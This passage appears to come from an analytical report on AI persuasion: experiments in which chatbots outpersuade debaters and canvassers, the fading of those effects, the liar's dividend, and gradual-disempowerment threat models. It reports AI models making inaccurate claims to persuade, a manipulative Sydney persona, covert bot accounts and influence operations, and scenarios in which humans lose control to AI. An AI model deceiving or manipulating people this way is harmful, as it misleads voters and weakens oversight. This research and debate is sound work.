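His most ambitious evidence comes from the midterm elections. If AI messages were changing minds, the party that used them most should have gained support late in the race, and the polls should have missed some of that gain. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Outside elections, he cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a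 six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts to make them look popular.

Tadepalli concludes that the experiments make persuasion easier than it usually is. Participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to stop someone from slamming the door. He calls getting a stranger to care about a debate a fuzzy task, meaning one that is hard to evaluate, unlike winning the debate, which is fairly easy to measure. He thinks persuasion offers a rare check on whether AI's progress extends to such tasks. If it doesn't extend to persuasion, he sees less reason to expect it in fields like AI research.

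The election evidence is weaker than it looks, because using AI to make an advertisement is different from having an AI persuade voters itself. The Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes an AI-generated advertisement that showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas, in a dress and singing about transgender children. AI supplied the pictures for a familiar attack. The article also reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, paid $170,000 for a service that holds personalised text conversations with voters, which is much closer to what the experiments tested. We therefore can't tell from the Republicans' spending on advertisements which party had more of this kind of AI persuasion.

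Polls could not have detected a realistic effect. Tadepalli mentions a campaign whose chatbot got a reply from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Suppose a party had messaged every voter in the country and got the same reply rate, that each person who replied moved 10 points on the attitude scale, and that half of that shift lasted until polling day. The average shift across the electorate would have been 0.017 × 10 × 0.5, or about 0.09 points. Even on the generous assumption that each point was worth a full percentage point of votes, the effect would have been far smaller than a polling error of four points.

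The low response is good evidence that attention is scarce. Yet 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, several times as long as the conversations in the main experiments. The chatbot could hold some people's attention once they replied, but that doesn't prove it changed their votes.

### How soon should anyone have noticed?

Hackenburg and colleagues published their experiments only about five months before polling day. In that time, a campaign that wanted to act on them had to buy a service, test it and change plans it had already paid for. National elections are also infrequent. If the capability date is autumn 2025, the midterms were the first US national election that could have shown any effect, and one election is a very small sample.

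The two main arguments for a long interval conflict on the speed of adoption. Tadepalli's argument depends on fast adoption, because otherwise the missing effects are weak evidence about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption, so on their account a quiet first year would be normal even if AI were a superb persuader. Someone who accepts both arguments can't count the quiet midterms as full evidence for each. And if Tadepalli is right about the speed of adoption, a future AI that could win people's attention might disrupt an election soon after it appeared.

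Influence operations are a better test of his inference, since their operators have strong motives and few scruples. Operators were using ChatGPT by 2024 but failed to win an audience, which shows that fluent text alone isn't enough. But the models in OpenAI's first report were older than most of those that beat the experts, and writing posts for strangers is a different task from holding a conversation. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, and its records would not include an operation that ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

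Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has ever seen an anonymous account change somebody's mind by posting an AI-written slogan. Probably few people have, but someone persuaded by a better bot would remember only a stranger with a good argument. The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView did change minds on a real forum, which is an exception to the claim that no such evidence exists, but a limited one. People go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so they give a persuader the attention that a campaign has to work to get.

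A careful researcher might miss a small effect too. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, she would need to survey nearly two million people whom the campaign had contacted, and as many whom it had not, to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift of 0.09 points at the usual standard of statistical significance. Simon and Altay also acknowledge a lag between the first effects of a new technology in politics and the studies that assess them. A huge swing towards the only party using AI would have been hard to overlook, so the midterms are evidence against one. But we can't tell from them whether AI's effect was small, delayed or cancelled.

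If Tadepalli and Linch are right about what AI still lacks, it may not yet be capable of real-world persuasion. The experiments show when AI became able to win an argument with someone who had agreed to listen. A campaign must also get people to listen, and no one has established when AI will be able to do that. Disruption could therefore come many years after AI first won arguments in experiments, but within months of its becoming able to get people to listen.

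## The case that disruption builds up without a clear date

Some people think the harm may build up without any event that someone could date afterwards, such as a changed election result. People who expect a short interval and people who expect a long one both tend to picture such an event. In the gradual view, AI slowly changes who writes the news, who advises officials and whom lonely people talk to, until humans have lost much of their influence over society. The communication researcher Saifuddin Ahmed gave a milder version of this view after the midterms of November 2026, in which AI advertisements had no obvious effect on the result. He warned in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* that the bigger threat is a slow erosion of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure.

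### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because institutions need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, and the companies that run it pay most of the taxes, that reason weakens. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover, because firms and governments choose AI where it is cheaper or works better, and those that refuse lose out to competitors that use it.

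Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would also remove some informal checks on government, because people can refuse to fire on a crowd or use their discretion when a rule is cruel. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

The closest thing to evidence for this argument is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its money from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become more independent of their people. But Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. It still taxes and employs its citizens, though, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed them.

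The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed human minds to survive, which limited how harmful they could become, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, choose and spread ideas themselves, an idea could flourish while the people around it suffered. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message to find the one that best exploits a human weakness. People slowly became wary of spam and online propaganda, but they might not have time to become wary of a charming AI companion.

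An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. Sydney shows that a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI to another, but it spread because people found it fascinating, so humans still did much of the selecting of what spread.

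A healthy institution might be able to correct a failing one. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If the government protected people from manipulative AI by regulating what they could read, it would gain power over their opinions. These dangers are real, but they don't prove that every correction would fail. Governments already pay pensions to millions of people who no longer work, and pensioners remain a powerful group of voters.

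### Harms that make one another worse

The philosopher Adam Bales doesn't need institutions to stop depending on people. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and a concentration of wealth.
- These harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
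- The combined harm could cause an existential catastrophe, which means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Suppose, with invented figures, that disinformation alone would do 2 units of harm and unemployment alone would do 3. If disinformation also stops politicians from agreeing on help for the unemployed, unemployment might do 8 units of harm, and the total would be 10 instead of 5. A researcher who studied only the direct effects of disinformation would still find 2 units and miss the 5 it added by making unemployment more harmful.

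Bales argues that the harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond to problems. Inequality can cause unrest, and repeated emergencies can exhaust a government, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people who can pay to avoid a problem have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong. The effects can also form a loop in which disinformation disrupts society, people lose their jobs as a result, and those who feel alienated become more willing to believe disinformation.

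This would explain how AI persuasion could matter without deciding an election. Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results. He also admits that harms can offset each other, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He sets such cases aside because he is exploring how things could go badly wrong, as NASA does when it studies how a mission might fail. His model is a reason to look for interactions between harms, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

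### Doubt without persuasion

Kulveit et al. and Bales focus mostly on AI that is more capable or more widespread than it is now. Damage to trust could begin sooner, because a fake can do harm even if nobody believes it. In 2019 the legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get from the existence of fakes. When people know that any recording might be fabricated, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake.

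*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the dividend as a probability:

liar's dividend = 1 − probability that an unsigned recording is genuine

A signed recording carries a cryptographic code that a forger can't copy. Suppose 100 unsigned, damaging recordings of politicians are in circulation, of which 90 are genuine and 10 are fake. Someone who knew only these numbers would give a politician's denial a 10% chance of being true. If 80 of the genuine recordings were signed, politicians couldn't plausibly deny those. But 10 of the remaining 20 would be fake, so a denial of an unsigned recording would have a 50% chance of being true. Signatures would therefore protect most evidence but make it easier to dismiss a whistleblower whose phone is too old to sign recordings. The credibility of a denial also depends on how common people think fakes are, so alarm about fakes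 can make denials more believable even when fakes are rare.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real scandals involving four politicians, and then read a response in which the politician claimed that the story was fake. This claim won the politician more support than an apology or silence did when participants had read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. Claiming that the story was fake didn't reduce participants' general trust in the media.

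The experiments also suggest that the tactic may not depend on AI. Calling a real scandal fake worked at least as well as an ordinary denial, but politicians have always been able to deny things. Schiff and colleagues found no consistent drop in belief in the scandal, so some supporters may have wanted an excuse to stay loyal. Their examples include a Spanish foreign minister who spoke of fake photographs after police violence in Catalonia in 2017, well before today's image generators. But convincing fake video is much easier to make now than when they published, so real video may now be easier to dismiss as fake than it was in their experiments.

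This doubt can also hurt honest people. A novelist who has never used a chatbot, for example, could lose sales because readers suspect that AI wrote the book. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of online reviews, points out that Amazon customers can suspect any book whose origin they can't verify. It cites earlier research in which readers trusted AI-written text less when they believed it was mixed in with human writing.

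### What surveys and experiments have measured

In the Reuters Institute's annual survey for 2026, of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, only 37% trusted the news, the lowest figure in ten years. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 places, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. The survey doesn't isolate AI as the cause. Trust fell most in the Philippines, by ten points. In *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, Chua (2026) links that drop to political division, attacks on the media, and a shift towards social media and online creators, as well as to AI tools. Worry about false news also predates chatbots. In a 2019 survey cited by Schiff and colleagues, 89% of Americans said they came across made-up news at least sometimes.

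Experiments can isolate one small part of AI's effect. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which employs one of the researchers. More than 17,000 readers took a quiz. Half had to spot AI-generated pictures and got 28% of the answers right, barely better than guessing among four options. The other half had to say where news photographs were taken and got 88% right.

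The harder quiz made readers much more worried about misinformation but lowered their trust in the newspaper by only about 0.02 points, from 2.91 out of 3. They visited its website 2.5% more often over the next three days, and five months later about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain that when fakes make other sources less reliable, a source that can check its facts becomes more valuable, even if people trust it slightly less.

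This is good evidence that people can doubt AI content without giving up on reliable news. But 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and people who trust no newspaper have no comparable source to turn to. A smaller survey in February 2026, with a different sample, found no detectable effect on worry or trust. That is reassuring about the effect of taking a single quiz, but less so about the effect of seeing fakes every day for years.

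In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some participants watched videos about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art. The videos made them more likely to call news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Warnings about AI can therefore produce indiscriminate doubt, which benefits liars.

### What would count against it

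If AI is damaging trust, trust should fall faster than it did before generative AI became common, and faster among people who encounter more AI fakes, after allowing for other differences between them. If neither happened over the next several years, the claim that AI is steadily eroding trust would look weak. The 19 places where trust didn't fall in 2026 are already evidence against a uniform decline, although some other change may have hidden AI's effect there.

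The argument that institutions will stop needing people requires a different test. If AI did most of a government's work and generated most of its revenue, yet voters could still remove its leaders and change its policies as easily as before, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues. No government depends on AI nearly this much, so neither today's working democracies nor today's distrust can show whether the argument is right.

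Supporters of the gradual view can reply that AI doesn't need to have started a trend to make it worse. Kulveit and colleagues themselves cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence public attitudes and the law. They think AI is different because it could remove the limits that come from needing human workers and believers. They also warn that people may lose influence even while the economy grows and public services improve, so neither improvement would rule out a problem.

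The warning about good news is reasonable, but it could make the view impossible to refute. If disempowerment is consistent with both rising and falling living standards, living standards can't be evidence for or against it. Supporters need to say in advance how they would measure human influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including the share of popular culture that humans create and AI's role in policymaking. But they admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people.

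### Forecasting without a date

As with fraud losses, the date given to a gradual decline depends on the threshold chosen. If trust in news fell by one point a year from 37%, it would reach 35% in 2028 and 20% fifteen years later, in 2043.

Some people who expect a gradual process do give dates. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to its own extinction. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. His forecast concerns industries that can run without people, not how long manipulation would take to disrupt society.

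Gradual harm could also end in a sudden collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many small AI harms weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Such a collapse would have a date, but the trigger might be a crisis that a healthier society would have survived, so the date would be a poor guide to when the damage was done.

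Where no threshold stands out, forecasters can predict the value of an indicator in a given year, such as the share of people who use AI for news. The share of people worldwide who get news from chatbots each week has risen from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among active users, 44% trust AI-generated news and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. The low number of clicks is arguably more worrying than the rise in use, because someone who never checks a source won't notice when the chatbot misrepresents it.

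General trust is a limited indicator, since people should distrust unreliable sources. The German readers rated *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.91 out of 3 and TikTok at 0.26, so a fall in their average trust could mean that they trusted good journalism less or that they had become warier of rumours. It would be better to measure how well people distinguish true stories from false ones, as the Canadian experiment did, and to repeat the test every year with new material.

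Dependence on AI advice also needs a better measure than how often people ask for it, because an official may consult an AI every day and still overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers could plant errors in the AI advice given to officials in training exercises and count how many the officials catch. If that number fell year after year, it would be an early sign that people were losing control of decisions they still formally made.

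## How much one conversation changes a person, and for how long

How quickly AI could disrupt a society depends partly on how much one conversation with it can change a person's views. Researchers have measured this better than any of the later steps toward disruption. In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement, exchange messages with a chatbot for about ten minutes, and then rate their agreement again.

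Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, led three of the main studies. One compared AI models with each other, one tested whether AI could get people to act, and one was the contest with debaters and canvassers.

### Conversations, messages and advertisements

Early research gave little reason to think that AI would outdo people. In 2023 Huang and Wang published a meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, a later study of anti-smoking messages, reports that they found AI and humans about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI worse at changing what people intended to do. AI had more effect than humans on behaviour when it only delivered a message, as a newsreader does, but not when it held a conversation.

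Newer AI models persuade people more in conversation than through a written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by one of the models. GPT-4o's message moved readers by about 7 points, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 10, or 41% more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, conversation moved people 52% more than the message did. Participants could have left with their full fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven.

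*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the better guide on this question because they were large enough to reliably detect a difference of three points.

Effects are smaller when the conversation is about a famous politician. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 adults talked to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the AI moved their preference between the candidates by a couple of points, which he called "not a huge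 effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump AI. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. These figures are shares of people, so they are closer to votes than a shift on an attitude scale is. But they compare people whom two AIs pushed in opposite directions, so one AI alone would have a smaller effect. The American shifts from before the conversation to after it were 2.1 and 1.4 points.

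The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could make them more guarded than a voter who doesn't realise what a chatbot is doing. One experiment suggests that suspicion weakens persuasion without eliminating it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party cut its effect by 28%.

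Rand's comparison with advertisements relied on other people's experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a direct comparison from August 2025, on whether immigrants living in the United States illegally should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge local students. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, while four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. Chen and Kalla had found no such advantage over video in an earlier experiment, and they attribute the change to newer models. The chatbots also had more time with each person than the video did, typically writing about 600 words over seven turns.

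### The contest with experts

The latest capability date for persuasion in text comes from the experiments that showed AI beating expert humans. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In three of the four experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten issues in British politics.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
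|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the humans a good chance. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of these three groups could win up to £1,000.

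No individual was reliably more persuasive than the AI's average, and the highest estimate for humans was 9.9 points, about 4 points below AI's. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human. AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues.

After losing, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The gap between humans and AI shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. These figures compare humans and AI within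 each experiment, whereas the table pools the experiments.

Some of AI's lead may come from the experiment's rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, so the results don't show that AI is more persuasive than a friend, a doctor or anyone else the listener already trusts.

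### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's advantage in supplying information by counting fact-checkable claims, such as a figure for how much rents rose last year. In the contest with experts, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation.

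To test whether this advantage explained AI's lead, the researchers slowed the AI down. They aimed for an average reply of 51 words after a delay of 92 seconds, roughly matching the debaters, and the number of claims fell to about 12. This AI and the coached debaters differed by an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their enjoyment fell by only about 6 points, and the AI seemed more human to them.

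Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Adjusting for the number of claims left no clear difference between humans and AI.

The result with the slowed-down AI is strong evidence that AI needs its speed and length to beat experts, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the researchers changed speed, length and number of claims together. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. But people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without absorbing any of them, and the researchers say their data can't rule this out.

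Other experiments give mixed support. The 2025 comparison of models tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction with newer models and found no overall benefit. The instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people taking its side from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

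Chen and colleagues had an AI rate the tactics in 4,790 conversations. Heavy use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion, but suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, were. The chatbot may have made those suggestions mostly to people who were already changing their minds, in which case the suggestions resulted from persuasion rather than causing it.

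Lin and colleagues did the opposite and told some of their AIs not to use facts. In Canada this cut the rise in support for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It made no significant difference to the vote for Carney, or to the first-round vote for either Polish candidate. Information therefore seems to explain much of AI's lead over humans in typed conversation, but giving a model more facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

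### What makes a model more persuasive

How soon AI becomes more persuasive depends on how developers improve it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Their only known difference was in post-training, the later stage when a developer shapes how a model behaves. Changes to post-training can therefore make a model much more persuasive without the cost of building a larger one.

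The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least a dozen candidate replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations barely made it more persuasive. For the most advanced models, choosing between candidate replies added only about 0.6 points, perhaps because the candidates were already similar.

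The small model's improvement matters for how soon society could be disrupted, because it means someone who wants a fairly persuasive AI doesn't need a leading developer's best model.

Personalisation did little in these experiments, as Simon noted. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and trained some models on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. An earlier study of GPT-4, published in 2025 by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, seemed to show a larger benefit. In September 2026 they corrected a calculation error in that paper (*Author Correction*, 2026), and GPT-4's gain from personalisation was no longer statistically significant, although the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial gain.

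### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims across the 2025 study as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under most instructions but 62% when it was told to focus on facts and evidence. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

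*How do AI models persuade?*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model making many claims runs out of reliable facts and starts using weaker material. The inaccurate claims themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

In the contest with experts, people were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied no matter how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. An honest campaign can therefore persuade people about as well as a dishonest one, but being careless with facts does little to hurt a dishonest campaign.

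Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that an AI combining the best model, instructions and training from the 2025 study would have an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote or give money, and an AI that changes people's opinions may not be the best at getting them to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults. Several AI models tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind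 the petition.

AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

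Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and letting the AI mix all the strategies increased it by 23.7. However, a correlation is hard to detect with only eight strategies whose effects on signing were fairly similar. The experiments show that success at changing opinions is a poor guide to which AI will get people to act, but not that opinions and actions are unrelated in any one person.

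The two effects also occurred mainly in different people. AI changed opinions mostly among those who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mostly among those who already had. Similarly, in the American election experiment, the AI was better at changing the preferences of people who supported the other candidate, but it made people more likely to say they would vote only when it supported their own candidate. Many participants were already certain that they would vote, which limited how much the AI could increase their stated likelihood of voting.

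In the donation experiment, part of the contest with experts, the AI was better than the experts at changing behaviour as well as opinions, which might seem to contradict the petition results. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. The AI was therefore slightly more than three times as effective, a little higher than the ratio in the first version of the paper.

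But the researchers had changed the AI's strategy from arguing about an issue to describing what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked in the petition experiments. The two studies are therefore compatible. AI can outperform professionals at getting people to act, but a developer can't find the best AI for this by checking which one changes the most opinions.

This gives opinions and actions separate capability dates. Nobody has shown that AI outperforms experts at changing how people actually vote.

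### Experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation also measured beliefs and actions. After participants had at least five exchanges with the AI, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether they would act on their final opinion. The researchers asked them to commit in principle in one task and to commit money in another.

Manipulative cues did not predict success well in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, whereas the number of factual claims predicted how persuasive an AI was in political argument. The effects in Akbulut's experiments also varied by country and subject, while AI was more persuasive than human experts on every political issue tested. But those issues all came from British politics, so this difference may partly reflect the wider range of countries and subjects in Akbulut's experiments.

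The effect sizes can't be compared with those in the other experiments, because the control group here read slanted cards, while control groups in the others chatted about something else. A 5-point shift beyond the effect of the cards could therefore represent more persuasion than a 5-point shift beyond the effect of a neutral conversation.

The experiments also can't isolate the effect of manipulation, because an AI may use guilt in one sentence and a good argument in the next, which is why the researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Still, instructing the AI to manipulate people helped on only a few measures, and having a model invent facts failed to make it more persuasive. These results suggest that an AI gains little from manipulation or false claims in a single conversation with a stranger. Manipulation that depends on affection or loneliness may need a much longer relationship.

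### What remains after ten months

Most of the effect of a conversation disappears. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Scientific American reports that many of Lin and colleagues' American participants still felt persuaded a month later.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with experts. In September 2026, 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues answered the same questions again, in most cases about ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI kept about a seventh of its effect, at least as large a share as the humans kept.

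The researchers found no sign that the donation effect lasted. About four and a half months later, they gave people in that experiment another £1 and the same choice. Neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group. A brief effect is enough for a fundraiser who collects the money on the spot, but not for one who wants regular donors.

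The one-month and ten-month results come from different models, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades early. If an effect of 12.9 points kept shrinking to about 40% of its size every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The 1.9 points that remained suggest that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest. They are also good evidence that people weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since people had little reason to keep doing that for most of a year.

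An AI that talks to someone the evening before an election may therefore have nearly its full effect on polling day, while one that talked to the same person the previous winter would have little. If everyone in a country had only one conversation with a persuasive AI, most of the effect on them would fade within months, but the results of anything they had done in the meantime, such as electing a government, would remain.

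Repetition could make up for the decay. If each conversation added 10 points and 40% of the total remained a month later (both figures are invented), the effect of a single conversation would fall to 4 points after one month and 1.6 after two. With a conversation every month, the effect would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. It would be close to 17 after the third conversation.

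For a person who has a conversation every week, the same arithmetic predicts a peak effect of nearly 50 points, half the length of the scale. That is hard to believe, because people would probably get bored, hear the same arguments again or start to argue back. Little is known about repetition, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that future experiments should test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. Until someone runs those experiments, the laboratory results are a better guide to a campaign that gets one reply from a voter than to a chatbot that the same voter consults every day.

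## How many people AI persuasion can reach

Much of the disagreement about how soon AI could disrupt an election is about how many voters will ever have a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Conversations in the contest with experts typically lasted 14 minutes, and a campaign can't pay a whole electorate to talk for that long. A campaign has to go looking for voters, and the evidence suggests that few will respond. But voters have begun to seek out chatbots themselves, which gives the companies that run them an audience that no campaign could pay to reach.

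### The price of a persuaded voter

Zhongren Chen and colleagues tried to work out what this attention costs. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, since published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science, they divide persuasion into two steps. A voter first has to receive a message and then has to accept it, and most experiments measure only the second step. Counting both, the researchers estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The journal version gives $75 as the upper figure, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

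The estimate starts from an experiment on support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants. Talking to a chatbot and watching a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, each effect had shrunk to about 5 points, or about one more supporter for every 20 people who talked to the chatbot. The researchers count that person as a persuaded voter, although they measured opinions about college fees, not votes.

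They then tested what it costs to get someone to talk to a chatbot.

| How the researchers found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta that offered $1 to talk | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research | $2.39 | $48 |

The $100 figure for conventional advertising depends on a much rougher assumption. The researchers assumed that showing someone a YouTube ad that can't be skipped costs 5 cents. They also assumed that the video would work less well on YouTube than in their experiment, where they had told people to pay close attention. Twelve experts' estimates of how much of the effect would remain ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, which means that one viewer in 2,000 is persuaded, at a cost of $100 for each person persuaded.

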